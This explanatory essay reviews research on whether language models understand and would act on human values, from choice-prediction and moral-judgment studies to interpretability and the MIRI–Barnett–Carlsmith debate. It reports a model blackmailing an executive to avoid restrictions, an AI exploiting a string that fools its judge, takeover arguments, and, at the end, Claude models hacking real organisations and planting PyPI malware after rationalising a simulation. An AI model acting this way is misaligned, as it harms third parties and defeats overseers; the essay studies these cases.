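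Liu and Ding (2025), in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, doubted that Centaur understood its instructions. They replaced each task description with "Please choose option A". Neuroscience News reports that Centaur kept choosing the answers that had been correct for the original questions. It must have been relying on patterns in the answer options or elsewhere in the prompt. This is a serious weakness in a model used to predict what people want, because what a person chooses usually depends on what the choice is about.

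Other critics object to treating Centaur as an account of the mind. *Not Even Wrong* (2025) argues that it leads towards a model of behaviour with no cognition in it, and *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) questions inferring human-like mechanisms from human-like answers. These objections matter less here, since a machine could predict what people want without working as a human mind does. Centaur may also help researchers find theories that it does not itself contain. In *Sparks of In Silico Cognitive Science* (2026), AI agents running on Gemini 3.1 Pro developed theories from experiments that each had 25 participants simulated by Centaur. Some of the theories carried over to ten experiments with real people.

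### One person's choices

A model that accurately predicts the average dieter's choices may predict a particular dieter's poorly. In 2024 Joon Sung Park and colleagues recorded two-hour interviews with 1,052 Americans and gave each transcript to a language model, which then answered a long social survey as that person. The models gave the same answer as the person about 69 per cent of the time. People repeated only about 81 per cent of their own answers two weeks later, so the models matched people's answers about 85 per cent as often as people matched their own. Models given only a person's age, sex, race and politics did clearly worse. The 69 per cent figure can't be compared with the 68 per cent accuracy of the surrogates who guessed relatives' medical choices, because the questions were so different.

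An interview lets people explain themselves. Kim, Kovach and colleagues (2026), in *Can an LLM Learn Preferences from Choice Data?*, tested whether models can learn from choices alone. They simulated customers who repeatedly split a budget between two investments, knowing that a coin toss would decide which one paid out. Each customer valued a split by the formula

U = w × u(better result) + (1 − w) × u(worse result), where w = 1 / (2 + β)

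Here u is the value a customer places on a sum of money. It rises more slowly as the sum grows, which makes the customer dislike risk, and ρ sets how strong this effect is for each customer. β measures how much a customer dislikes ending up with the worse result. At β = 0 both results of a fair coin toss count equally, as they should, while at β = 0.9 the worse result carries about 66 per cent of the weight. With ρ at 0.5, a customer with β at 0 would accept as little as a guaranteed 64 in place of an even chance of 100 or 36. A customer with β at 0.9 would accept as little as about 54.

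GPT-5, Gemini and Claude each saw up to 125 of a customer's past choices and recommended splits for 25 new budgets. For a fairly typical customer, GPT-5 came within about 5 per cent of the ideal split after seeing five past choices, but seeing 125 did not improve its advice. It learned how much a customer disliked risk much better than how much the customer hated disappointment. In the typical case, its recommendations stayed close to those for a textbook rational investor, who has no aversion to disappointment (a β of zero). Other researchers have found that models overestimate how rational people are. Gemini learned mainly about customers who strongly hated disappointment. Claude learned both traits across most of the range, as did three standard statistical methods, so the choices did contain the information that GPT-5 missed.

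The customers were programs that always followed the formula, so the models did not face the hardest part of the problem, which is working out why a person chooses as she does. A real investor might put 66 per cent of the weight on the worse result because she hates disappointment, which good advice would respect, or because she is a pessimist who thinks coins usually land against her, which good advice would correct. Both investors would make the same 125 choices, so recovering β perfectly would not show Claude which of them it was advising.

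### The spread of views

An average also hides disagreement. In the test by Schröder and colleagues, people's ratings of campaigning to free rightfully convicted prisoners varied widely, with a standard deviation of 2.93 points. GPT-4o-mini rated the same act ten times with a standard deviation of only 0.07, so asking the model the same question repeatedly reveals little about how much people disagree. In several of the studies in *Diminished Diversity-of-Thought*, the GPT model gave nearly the same answer on every run, which the paper calls a "correct answer" effect. A kind friend and a cynic who asked such a model about the dieter would both get the same confident answer.

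Wu and colleagues avoided this problem by asking the models to estimate what share of people would give each answer. The results are in the second column of scores in the table of models. The best models closed most of the gap between the score for random guessing and 0.05, the distance between the answers of one half of the participants and those of the other half. So a model that always gives the same verdict may still be able to predict that people will disagree.

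Averaging can also make a model look more consistent than it is. Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Do large language models rank moral values?*, asked GPT-5.2, Gemini, DeepSeek, Grok and Llama 4 which of two wrongs was worse. The wrongs included causing physical harm, betraying a group and violating something sacred. A model's choices form a ranking only if they contain no circles. If it rates harm worse than betrayal and betrayal worse than sacrilege, it must also rate harm worse than sacrilege.

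Five models each judged 12 sets of wrongs. Of these 60 cases, 36 produced a ranking, only eight of them decisively. Reversing the order of each pair changed the ranking, or whether there was one, in 26 of 30 cases. Yet averaging each model's answers over all 12 sets gave four of the five a tidy ranking much like most people's, with physical harm as the worst wrong and betrayal or something close to it as the mildest. For GPT-5.2, DeepSeek and Grok, the averaged ranking didn't match the result from any single set. People's choices also change with the order of the options, and these models had to answer without reasoning first, so the test may have made them look less consistent than they can be. But the averages alone would have suggested that the models share a stable human scale of values.

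*Robustness of large language models in moral judgements* finds a similar problem with testing language models on the "Moral Machine", an experiment that asks whom a self-driving car should spare when its brakes fail. The paper concludes that earlier findings about the models' preferences "cannot be upheld" because the results depended on how researchers presented the question.

The people language models match best are mostly those who write a lot in English. According to *Can large language models help augment English psycholinguistic datasets?*, models' moral ratings fit English speakers' ratings well but are less close to those of people around the world. In 2023, Mohammad Atari and colleagues compared GPT's answers to international survey questions with those of people in dozens of countries. The more a country differed culturally from the United States, the less its people's answers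 resembled GPT's (r = −0.70).

Esin Durmus and colleagues at Anthropic reported in 2023 that one of the company's models gave answers closest to those of people in the United States and some European and South American countries. Translating a question did not necessarily bring the model's answers closer to those of people who speak the language. Telling it to answer as someone from a particular country did move its answers towards that country's, but the answers sometimes relied on stereotypes. People on Yasawa, in Fiji, give intention less weight in moral judgments than people in Los Angeles do, so a model asked how Yasawans would judge an honest mistake might apply American standards or a caricature of Fijian ones.

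## Do language models take over human assumptions about people, or build human-like machinery?

Language models that judge Yasawans by American standards probably do so because Americans wrote far more of the text the models were trained on. A model's correct judgments about people can also come from its training text. People who write about what somebody did usually also explain it, excuse it or complain about it, and a model trained on their writing learns from those explanations too.

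A till receipt shows that somebody bought a cake. A post on a dieting forum the next morning might begin "I caved again", where "caved" implies that the writer felt an urge, resisted it for a while, gave in and doesn't stand by the result. To predict posts like this, a program has to learn when people write "I caved" rather than "I treated myself" or "I forgot it had butter in it". It thereby learns which acts people count as lapses, choices or accidents, and picks up these interpretive assumptions much as a child does by listening to adults.

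Armstrong described a superintelligent AI with access to all of Wikipedia and all social science research that could predict people perfectly and still conclude that they are fully rational. Such an AI could also describe dieters as giving in to temptation, as language models readily do, because it would know that people talk this way. It could predict every word of Wikipedia's articles on dozens of human biases without having any reason to agree with them. Similarly, an atheist can learn a church's teaching on sin well enough to say how a priest would judge a new case, and still think that nothing is a sin.

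Armstrong's AI and a language model differ partly in what their makers want them to do. Developers train a language model to produce what people would write, and later to give answers that people approve of, so it uses the human account of lapses and mistakes whether or not anyone could prove that account correct. Armstrong has suggested something similar. If an AI already understood human concepts, it might be enough to give it a collection of psychology research and tell it to treat the findings as roughly true. That instruction would be much shorter than a full description of human biases. But someone would still have to choose the research, and two careful readers might draw different assumptions from it.

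Language models may have picked up from text the generalisations people make about each other, such as that temptation grows when nobody is looking. They may also have built a working imitation of a person, which they run to predict what somebody would feel or do. Or they may get human-looking answers by a method that people don't use. Their mistakes offer some clues, because models that copied people's assumptions should make the same mistakes that people make about each other.

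### Agreeing with people and being right about them

Liu, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Assume People Are More Rational than We Really Are*, gave five models from 2024 two tasks from psychology. In one, the models predicted which of two gambles a person would choose, such as a certain $5 or a 50% chance of $10. The researchers compared the predictions with real choices on 9,831 problems, each answered by at least 15 people. A gamble's *expected value* is the sum of its prizes, each multiplied by its probability. Someone who cared only about average winnings would always choose the gamble with the higher expected value, but real people often chose the other one.

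The table shows how strongly the models' predictions correlated with people's choices and the expected-value rule, with and without an instruction to reason step by step.

| Who chose or predicted | Match with people, no reasoning | Match with the rule, no reasoning | Match with people, reasoning | Match with the rule, reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 0.38 | 0.18 | 0.46 | 0.57 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.53 | 0.34 | 0.62 | 0.80 |
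| Claude 3 Opus | not tested | not tested | 0.58 | 0.76 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 0.60 | 0.41 | 0.64 | 0.93 |
| GPT-4o | 0.48 | 0.28 | 0.61 | 0.94 |
| People's own choices | – | 0.48 | – | 0.48 |

Reasoning made the predictions somewhat better, but it also made them follow the rule of choosing the higher average payoff much more closely than people do. The models seem to have worked out which gamble was worth more and assumed people would choose it. Suppose 70 people in 100 prefer a certain $45 to an even chance of $100, which is worth $50 on average. A model that reasons this way will predict that nobody takes the $45. When Liu and colleagues asked GPT-4o what monkeys would choose, its predictions were less rational and closer to what people had chosen.

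Without step-by-step reasoning, GPT-4 Turbo made a different mistake. The formula that best described its predictions was a mixture in which it sometimes weighed the odds properly and sometimes ignored them, treating a 1 per cent chance the same as a 99 per cent chance. This looks more like the model's own shortcut than something it picked up from people's ideas about each other.

The other task was Jern and colleagues' student experiment with 47 choices of sweets or electric shocks. The models compared the choices two at a time, across 1,081 pairs, and picked the one that was better evidence that the chooser liked item X. When GPT-4o reasoned step by step, its ranking correlated with the students' at 0.97 for sweets and 0.87 for shocks, compared with 0.65 and 0.51 without reasoning. Liu and colleagues reworded the task and shuffled the items to keep models from simply recalling the original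 experiment. For shocks, GPT-4o's ranking was closer to the students' than to the ranking from any rational formula the researchers tried (0.74 at best), and they suggest that it may share some of people's mental shortcuts.

So GPT-4o was poor at predicting what people do and very good at interpreting choices as people interpret them. Liu and colleagues explain this by saying that people also expect others to be more rational than they are. In 2006, David Faro and Yuval Rottenstreich found that people predicted others' choices between gambles to be closer to risk-neutral than they really were. This is the best evidence that models have copied human assumptions, since a general human misconception turned up in the models too. The evidence would be stronger if the researchers had also asked people to predict the same 9,831 choices, because we can't tell whether GPT-4o overestimates gamblers'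 rationality more than people do.

The 0.97 also measures only agreement. The students and the model were judging fictional choosers described on cards, so there was no true answer about how much anyone liked X. Two observers can agree because they share a false assumption. Suppose somebody keeps paying $2 for a lottery ticket with a one-in-a-million chance of $1 million, which is worth $1 on average. An observer who assumes that the buyer weighs the odds correctly must conclude that the buyer gets at least a dollar's worth of fun from the ticket. If the observer instead knows that people tend to overrate tiny chances, they will suspect a mistake and may show the buyer the odds. If the buyer's friend and the friend's AI both assume the buyer is rational, they will agree that the fun justifies the price, and the buyer will go on losing money.

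Liu and colleagues think the models may get their picture of people partly from edited writing, since editors remove mistakes from blogs, books and news articles before publication. They propose training some models to meet people's expectations and others to imitate what people do.

### Do newer models make the same mistake?

Later models are even more rational in their own choices. In *Mind the (DH) Gap!*, Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2026) offered gambles to 20 models and 360 Americans. The choices of the leading models trained to reason, including GPT-5.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, correlated with the best average payoff at 0.86 to 1. People's choices correlated with it at only 0.14, because the researchers had picked gambles where people tend to depart from the best average payoff. None of the leading models' choices correlated with people's above 0.42. Comparisons between openly available models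 suggested that training in mathematics explains most of the difference between models. *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) found that models which reason before answering follow the formal rules of rational choice more closely.

These studies tested what the models would choose themselves, which is a poor guide to what they know about people. A maths teacher who never buys lottery tickets may still know that her neighbours do. *Can Large Language Models Capture Human Risk Preferences?* (2025) is a more direct test. GPT-4o and o1-mini, a model trained to reason, predicted each participant's choices between lotteries from their age, gender, education and income. Both expected more caution than people showed, and o1-mini came closer. Models therefore don't always err towards rationality, and training in reasoning doesn't always make them worse at predicting people. Both did worse in Chinese than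 in English, although Chinese was closer to the participants' everyday language.

Newer models are also good at games in which they have to read an opponent. In *Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models*, Sohail, Zhong and colleagues (2026) had people and models play rock-paper-scissors against programs that reasoned to different depths about the other player. GPT-5 adjusted to each program and did better than people did. In another game, an employee decides whether to work or shirk while an employer decides whether to inspect. Three older models scored higher when the researchers told them to predict the employer's move before choosing their own. One of them, Gemini 2.0 Flash, raised its average payoff from 14.2 to 22.4 even though it predicted the employer's moves worse than chance, so accurate predictions don't explain its improvement. Sohail and colleagues warn that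 a person and a model can make the same choices through different processes.

### The same verdict for different reasons

A helper needs to know people's motives more than their preferences between gambles. In *Human-like moral judgments conceal divergent motive attributions in large language models*, Wu and Dreher (2026) compared five models with two groups of 125 and 742 people. In the story they used, Dr Schmitt bills a health insurer for services that patients never received. A colleague, Dr Bauer, finds out and either keeps quiet or reports it to the hospital, a regulator or a national newspaper. People and models used six-point scales to rate Dr Bauer's character and four possible motives: duty, a wish to help others, self-interest and hostility.

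The table shows how much the average ratings changed when Dr Bauer reported the fraud instead of keeping quiet. The human figures come from the smaller group.

| What they rated | People | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.5 Pro | DeepSeek-V3 | gpt-oss-120b | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wish to help | −0.01 | +2.60 | +2.15 | +1.74 | +3.52 | +0.65 |
| Hostility | +0.66 | −0.15 | +0.49 | −0.20 | −0.38 | +0.26 |
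| Duty | +2.55 | +3.62 | +4.95 | +1.74 | +3.93 | +0.62 |
| Self-interest | −0.80 | −0.73 | −2.76 | −1.06 | −3.07 | −0.31 |
| Good character | +1.23 | +2.27 | +2.21 | +1.12 | +2.61 | +0.62 |

Both people and models rated Dr Bauer more favourably for speaking up and treated it as a sign of duty. Every model also rated Dr Bauer as having a greater wish to help, but people did not. People suspected more hostility, and only Gemini's increase in suspected hostility fell within the margin of error of the increase among people (0.28 to 1.05). People who thought Dr Bauer hostile also tended to think worse of Dr Bauer's character, and this link was weaker in four of the five models.

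Comparing verdicts alone would not have shown this. Across the four versions of the story, the models' average ratings of Dr Bauer's character correlated with the smaller group's at 0.90 to 0.95. These correlations mean little because there are only four averages to compare. Llama's was 0.92 even though it rated keeping quiet and going to the newspaper almost identically, at 4.09 and 4.08.

If the models had simply taken over people's assumptions about whistleblowers, they should have taken over the suspicion too. Perhaps people praise whistleblowers in print but voice their doubts in private, so the text contains less suspicion than people feel. Or perhaps fine-tuning trains models to judge everyone favourably. Wu and Dreher leave the cause open and add that the models may just use rating scales differently. They tested one story and did not register their analysis in advance. Dr Bauer is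 also fictional, so nobody can check whether people or models judged the motives correctly. But a hospital manager who asked one of these models how staff would react to such a report would probably be told, correctly, that they would approve, and would not be warned about the resentment.

### Looking inside the models

Researchers can also examine a model's internal activity, the long lists of numbers it computes at each of its layers as it reads, and change those numbers to see what happens. Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, did this mainly with Llama 3 70B. In their stories, two people each fill a container with a drink. Suppose Bob fills a bottle with beer, Carla fills a cup with coffee, and the question is what Carla believes the cup contains. The researchers think the model finds the answer in these steps:

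1. As it reads, it marks each person, container and drink as coming first or second.
2. At each drink, it stores the marks of the person and container that go with it.
3. When it reaches the question, it uses the marks for Carla and the cup to find out that the drink it needs came second.
4. It goes back to the second drink and fetches the word "coffee".

They tested this by running the model on another story with new drinks in reversed order, so that the answer, "tea", came first. Then they copied internal activity from that story into the original one. When they copied it from a late layer, the model answered "tea". When they copied it from layers 34 to 52, the model answered "beer", which came first in the original story but is the wrong answer in both. That answer makes sense only if the model at that stage holds the instruction "take the drink that came first" and has not yet looked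 up which drink that is. If the story mentions that Carla can see what Bob does, the model adds a further mark and uses it to treat her as knowing what he knows.

This is more like using an index than imagining oneself as Carla, and it favours the idea that models have their own method. It may not extend far beyond these stories, which require only a record of who did what. A reader can't look up what Carla would like to drink unless the story mentions it.

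The evidence on feelings is different. *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues, 2026) studied Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model made by the researchers' own company, Anthropic. The researchers had the model write 1,200 short stories for each of 171 emotions. For each emotion, they averaged the model's internal activity over the stories and subtracted the average over all the emotions, which gave a direction in the model's activity. If the activity were only two numbers, averaging (3, 1) for stories about fear and (1, 1) overall, the direction for fear would be (2, 0). The researchers could then score any new text for an emotion by how far the model's activity pointed in that emotion's direction.

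These directions respond to situations as well as to emotional words. In one prompt, a cheerful user reports feeling great after taking Tylenol, a painkiller, and asks for help getting more. When the researchers raised the dose from 1,000 to 8,000 milligrams, the signal for "terrified" rose, although the user sounded just as happy. The directions also affect what the model does. Pushing the model towards "blissful" while it read about an activity made it more likely to choose that activity, and pushing it towards "hostile" made it less likely. In a test where an earlier version of the model could blackmail an executive to avoid restrictions, pushing it towards "desperate" made it blackmail more often, and pushing it towards "calm" made it do so less often.

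A representation that only labeled fearful or desperate language would not have these effects. The model seems to have learned how desperation affects people and to draw on this when selecting its next action. These effects are the strongest evidence that models build an imitation of human machinery. Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026), a summary for general readers, suggests that models may naturally develop "internal machinery that emulates aspects of human psychology".

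Sofroniew and colleagues also found that one set of directions represents the feelings of whoever is speaking, and a separate set represents those of the other person in the conversation. Neither set is specific to the AI assistant, because both also appear when two invented people talk to each other. According to simulation theory, people start with feelings of their own and use them to understand others. Claude seems to have done the reverse, learning from text how other people's feelings work and then using this to play a character itself.

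The imitation is also incomplete. *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?* (2026) compares the findings with research on humans and animals, in whom an emotion reorganises attention, motivation and the speed of decisions. Claude's emotion directions change its output without this reorganisation. Sofroniew and colleagues also found no lasting emotional state in the model, and they do not claim that it feels anything. The model has imitated the effect of feelings on what people say and do, which is the part that appears in writing.

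Models seem to learn moral concepts from text too. Yu, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models*, used a similar subtraction to find directions for care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity in seven models, each before and after fine-tuning. They used these directions to score Reddit posts and compared the scores with people's labels. The directions separated posts about loyalty, for instance, from the rest, and pushing a model along a direction shifted its moral answers as expected. The models already had this structure after pretraining, without being rewarded for good behaviour, and fine-tuning changed only parts of it. But a model can identify a post as being about loyalty without being able to predict how much its writer would sacrifice for a friend.

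### Good answers without moral competence

A model could also give acceptable moral answers because it has seen the questions before. Haas and colleagues, from Google DeepMind and several universities, published a plan in *Nature* in 2026 for testing whether this is the case. They distinguish moral performance, which means giving appropriate answers, from moral competence, which means giving them because of the considerations that matter. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) describes what Haas and colleagues call the facsimile problem: it is hard to tell whether a model is reasoning about a moral question or reproducing patterns from its training text.

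Joshua May, a philosopher in the group, explains its proposals in UAB Reporter (2026), a University of Alabama at Birmingham publication. The group proposes that researchers use cases that are new to the models, such as one in which artificial insemination makes a father his own half-brother. It also proposes varying the details of a case, both those that matter morally and those that don't. For example, lying to a spouse is usually wrong but usually fine when planning a surprise party, and whether it happens on a Monday or a Tuesday makes no difference.

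Suppose a test case has two details that matter and two that don't, and each can take two forms. That makes 16 versions, but a competent judge needs at most four different answers, one for each combination of the details that matter. A model that had memorised the original answer would give it for all 16 versions. A model that reacted to surface wording might change its answer when only an irrelevant detail changed, such as the day of the week. Schröder and colleagues ran a simple test of this kind by rewording descriptions of acts, and the models mostly kept giving the answer that suited the original wording.

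Competence in this sense does not obviously require feelings. May thinks that no current AI has this competence but that future systems might. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* mentions a stricter sense that includes motivation, responsibility and concern for others. Current models do not meet it. Someone who holds moral values is competent in this stricter sense, but a machine needs only the weaker kind to report what people value. *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (2026) proposes measuring competence without using people's answers as the standard. This has some appeal given the results on gambles, because a model can match people by sharing their mistakes.

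### Copying, simulating or something else

A model can both copy human assumptions and simulate people, since a simulation learned from text would use assumptions copied from that text. The evidence suggests that models use different methods for different tasks. In simple stories, they look up characters' beliefs, much as one uses an index. For gambles, the 2024 models seem to have calculated the best option and assumed that people would take it. Claude's handling of emotion comes closest to simulating a person.

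Language models' errors in negotiation could also fit simulation. *Mind or Message?* (2026) reports that models in mock negotiations have a weaker and more egocentric picture of the other side than their conversation implies. Negotiators who imagined themselves in the other side's position but kept some of their own wants would make egocentric errors, but so would negotiators who knew little about the other side.

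Researchers could run a sharper test based on the patients who lost both the feeling of disgust and the ability to recognise it in others. They could suppress a model's direction for disgust, then check whether the model gets worse both at acting disgusted and at working out what disgusts people. If both abilities suffered, the model would be using the same machinery for its own character and for others, as simulation requires. If only the acting suffered, its knowledge of other people's disgust would be separate.

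The argument that a learner needs brain-like motivation assumes that a learner needs feelings of its own to understand people's, and that a system trained only to predict has none. Claude's emotion directions are evidence against one of these assumptions, whether or not they count as feelings for this purpose. If they do, training on text produced feelings without anything like the brain's drives. If they don't, Claude can recognise danger in a cheerful message about painkillers without having feelings. This evidence covers only the feelings that people write about. The models that missed the suspicion of Dr Bauer may have lacked either some human drive or the relevant text, and Wu and Dreher's experiment does not distinguish between these explanations.

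## Does a model that knows what people value solve the problem?

Even if later models close these gaps, and one of them can describe a hospital's resentment of a whistleblower or a dieter's regret as well as any well-informed person, it would still have to act on that knowledge to be helpful. AI researchers have argued at length since GPT-4 came out in 2023 about how much of the problem would then remain.

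The AI researcher Matthew Barnett began the argument that year with an essay about the views of Yudkowsky, Nate Soares and Rob Bensinger, who all worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit known for its warnings about superintelligent AI. Barnett distinguished between understanding what people value and *specifying* it, which means telling anyone who asks how good an outcome is. An AI might understand human values but lie about them or stay silent. GPT-4 did answer when asked, and Barnett thought it could "transparently pinpoint to us which outcomes are good and which outcomes are bad" almost as well as an average person. He concluded that programmers could use a model like it as a "human value function" when training other AIs. He did not claim that GPT-4 cared about the outcomes it judged.

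Barnett also argued that MIRI's researchers had expected specification to be hard, and that they should now think the whole problem somewhat easier than before. One of his examples was Yudkowsky's *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* (2007), in which someone whose mother is trapped in a burning building uses a device that grants wishes literally, and wishes for her to be far from the centre of the building. The device may throw her out of it, because the wish didn't mention that she should survive. Another was a 2017 talk in which Soares said of the cartoon where Mickey Mouse enchants a broom to fill a cauldron and it floods the room that "as fictional depictions of AI go, this is pretty realistic". GPT-4 would be unlikely to misread either request.

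### Knowing and caring

Yudkowsky replied that he had never expected a superintelligence to have trouble predicting what people would approve of. He wrote that "getting a shape into the AI's preferences" is different from getting it into its "predictive model". He had used the wishing device, which isn't an AI and understands nothing, to show how much information human wishes contain, and all of that information has to end up in an AI's preferences. If human values were as simple as a single yes or no, training might instil them by luck. Soares remembered people arguing that an AI could learn about human values from Wikipedia, and that "the hard bit is in making it care".

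Barnett replied, correctly, that his essay had explicitly denied that MIRI thought AIs would fail to understand people, though he later said he should have worded it more carefully. After he explained again how understanding differs from specifying, Bensinger responded to the actual claim: "I don't think MIRI ever considered this an important part of the alignment problem". So the two sides agreed that GPT-4 understood a good deal and that this did not make it care. They disagreed about whether a usable specification was worth much. They also disagreed about what MIRI had said years earlier, but that matters less.

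Barnett accepted this summary of his case: a line of code can now ask a language model what is good, so pointing an AI at human values no longer takes much information. One reply was that a line of code could also dial a random phone number and ask whoever answered. People have always been able to get moral judgments from each other, but nobody has learned from this how to make a machine want what they recommend.

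A model's one advantage over the telephone is that it can judge millions of cases during another AI's training. Barnett thought this general approach was more likely than not to work, provided that engineers could also get the AI to adopt the goal they were training it for. Daniel Kokotajlo, another AI researcher, asked whether the AI would come to want whatever the judge rates highly or what is actually good for people. Either goal would earn the same marks in ordinary training. But if the AI later read a paper containing a string of text that makes the judge give top marks to anything, an AI that wanted high marks would use the text, while one that wanted to help people would not.

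### Values now and values after reflection

The two sides also meant different things by "human values", as a commenter on the essay pointed out. Barnett meant roughly what people say they value when asked and what they say they would do in various situations. Yudkowsky often means what people would value after ideal reflection, with more knowledge and more time to think, which he calls *coherent extrapolated volition*. For example, a dieter might say today that they want to be thin, but decide after a year of thought and better medical advice that they had wanted to be healthy all along and that a slice of cake with friends was fine.

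Current evidence tests only reported values. Studies compare language models' answers with people's ratings, choices and survey responses, and nobody has a record of what people would say after ideal reflection. Researchers could test a small part of what models know about reflective values by asking them to predict how people's answers change after hearing a good argument, but somebody would still have to decide which changes of mind count as reflection. Most people would call it learning if the dieter stopped wanting to be thin after reading medical research, but probably not if the cause was an advertisement for cake. Drawing that distinction requires another interpretive assumption, so the problem that Armstrong and Mindermann raised about behaviour also affects idealised values.

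Soares thought the hard part of specifying values was "singling out concepts that are robustly worth optimizing for", and that answering moral dilemmas as well as an average person doesn't show this ability. As a simplified example, suppose a model judges plans correctly, except that one plan in every 10,000 is harmful and still gets the top mark. Somebody who asks the model about their own plans will rarely be misled. But an AI that searches a million plans for the one the model marks highest will find about a hundred harmful plans with the top mark. If only ten good plans also get that mark, and the AI picks at random among all the top-marked plans, it will choose a harmful one 91 per cent of the time.

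Barnett asked for a prediction of something that people could do but models still couldn't by, say, 2028. Soares suggested training a model only on text from before 1990 and asking it what superintelligent machines should do. He did not expect the next generation of models to come up with an idea like coherent extrapolated volition, though he thought the test measured the relevant ability only indirectly.

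Barnett had a good answer to the demand for idealised values. Yudkowsky himself had written that he was not asking for perfect goals, and that current techniques could not achieve even "please don't disassemble literally everyone". He had also advised building AIs for limited tasks before attempting one that could safely run the world. An AI that has to cure a disease without hurting anybody needs to know what people ordinarily count as harm, and reported values may be enough for that.

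### Will trained motives be alien?

Yudkowsky and Soares set out their case at length in the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher at Anthropic, summarised its central argument in a talk that December:

1. AIs built with anything like current techniques will end up with a tangle of strange, alien drives that happen to produce well-rewarded behaviour in training.
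2. What these AIs want most will be a world that is worth almost nothing by human standards.
3. Superintelligent AIs of this kind will be able to take over the world and get what they want most.
4. If anyone builds superintelligent AI with such techniques, it will therefore take over and create a world that is worth almost nothing to people.

The argument for the first premise resembles the theorem about behaviour, but concerns a machine instead of a dieter. In *Why would an AI steer toward anything*, part of the book's online supplement, Yudkowsky and Soares imagine an AI that learns to paint a barn red. It might come to like smooth arm movements, bright colours or its owner's approving looks, and the barn would look the same in each case. *Brittle Unpredictable Proxies*, also in the supplement, adds that training an AI on people's approval does not distinguish doing what helps them from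 doing what makes them say it helped.

In *If AIs are trained on human data*, Yudkowsky and Soares accept that learning from human writing makes an AI more likely to end up with human concerns, but write that "this doesn't help much". They compare it to asking a million monkeys with typewriters for only the first act of *Hamlet* instead of all of Shakespeare, which improves the odds enormously but leaves them hopeless. In *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?* they add that even a near miss could be bad. A superintelligence with every human value except a liking for novelty might repeat the same "best" day forever, although they don't expect engineers to get that close.

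*Aren't developers regularly making their AIs nice and safe and obedient?* cites ChatGPT as early evidence that an AI can know what is friendly without acting on it. ChatGPT will say that feeding a psychotic person's delusions is harmful, yet it has fed such delusions in long conversations. But the paper allows that the model may lose track of what it knows six hours into a conversation, in which case the failure would be closer to forgetting than to not caring.

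Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, reply that flattery, cheating, blackmail and antisemitism, also among the book's examples, are "distinctly human, not alien". They run Mechanize, a company whose work critics say will destroy the world, so they are not neutral. They also reject the book's comparison of training to evolution. Evolution can change a brain only through genes, which hold none of what an animal learns in its lifetime, while training adjusts every connection in a network directly. They think training is more like bringing up a child, because somebody raised where everyone considers lending at interest immoral will very probably think so too.

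The distinction between genes and connections is a fair objection to the comparison with evolution. The example of lending is weaker, because a child already has human drives, and Yudkowsky argued long ago that kind parenting works only on a mind built to respond to it. Showing that an AI's faults are human doesn't make them safe either, since, as a commenter on the reply observed, a superintelligent human with selfish preferences would also be dangerous.

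### Could strange motives be safe enough?

Carlsmith finds the first premise plausible but uncertain. Models learn human concepts such as honesty early in training, and their good behaviour has carried over fairly well to situations they were not trained on. He thinks anyone who counts the failures as evidence should count the successes too. But his main objection is that the argument fails even if the motives are alien.

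He accepts for the sake of argument that the world would be worth little to people if an AI ran it and pursued slightly wrong long-term goals as hard as possible. But he thinks developers should build an AI that follows instructions and refuses opportunities to seize power, rather than one meant to run the world, and that such an AI could tolerate more error in its motives. He imagines one AI that cares about honesty and another that cares about "schmonesty", a concept that matches honesty throughout training but differs in some odd cases. If caring about honesty would stop the first AI from deceiving its way to power, caring about schmonesty may well stop the second, just as two honest people can disagree about unusual cases and both be trustworthy.

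Similarly, recognising a cat takes a less exact concept than producing the most cat-like image possible. Programs that identify cats make some mistakes no human would make, but they are right about most new photographs. In the example of the million plans, an AI that only checks whether a proposed plan breaks a rule is safer because it does not search for the judge's mistakes.

A good concept of honesty would not be enough for this to work, though. An AI that also pursues a long-term goal may find a way to seize power without lying, or decide that the goal is worth a lie. Carlsmith considers both problems serious. He says that nobody has yet given a good argument that small errors in such an AI's rules would probably lead to catastrophe, but this does not show that the errors would be harmless. He also calls relying on powerful AIs with strange motives an "extremely scary situation".

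Carlsmith calls motives "human-like" if they are built from human concepts. An AI that wanted only to make paperclips, as people understand paperclips, would have human-like motives in this sense. His dispute with Yudkowsky and Soares is therefore about the concepts in an AI's goals, and hardly at all about whether it has anything like hunger, shame or affection.

### A model that talked itself into it

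The clearest recent case of a model acting against what people wanted came from tests of hacking skill. Testers asked Claude models to break into a fictional company and told them they had no internet access, but a faulty set-up connected them to the real internet. In July 2026 Anthropic reported that models had broken into the systems of three real organisations. At the time, it suggested that they had done so because they believed the organisations were part of the simulation.

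In September, after a longer investigation, Anthropic withdrew that explanation. In the worst incident, Claude Mythos 5 decided to plant malicious software in PyPI, the public repository most programmers use to install Python packages. Early on, it wrote in its reasoning that the site's defences resembled those of the real internet, and that uploading the package to the real PyPI would be an attack and "not okay". It continued after deciding that it was probably in a simulation. Fifteen outside computers installed the package, and the model used a password leaked by one of them to enter a security company's database.

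Anthropic's researchers then replayed parts of the incident with changes:

| What the researchers changed | What happened |
|---|---|
| Showed separate copies of the model each piece of evidence by itself | The copies judged 79% of it to come from real systems, while the model had clearly done so in about 1% of its actions |
| Added signs that the internet was real, just before the model committed to its plan | It said the target might be real in 88% of replays instead of 11%, but still acted outside the exercise about 45% of the time |
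| Added a line saying outright that the computer it was contacting was on the public internet | It never uploaded the package by its original route, though in 22% of replays it looked for a simulated way to do so |
| Reminded it which systems the exercise covered | It stopped 90% of the time if the reminder was the last thing it had read, and 40% if the reminder came three steps earlier |

The model also admitted possible real harm more often when the researchers described its answer as a private note (27 per cent of the time, compared with 13 per cent).

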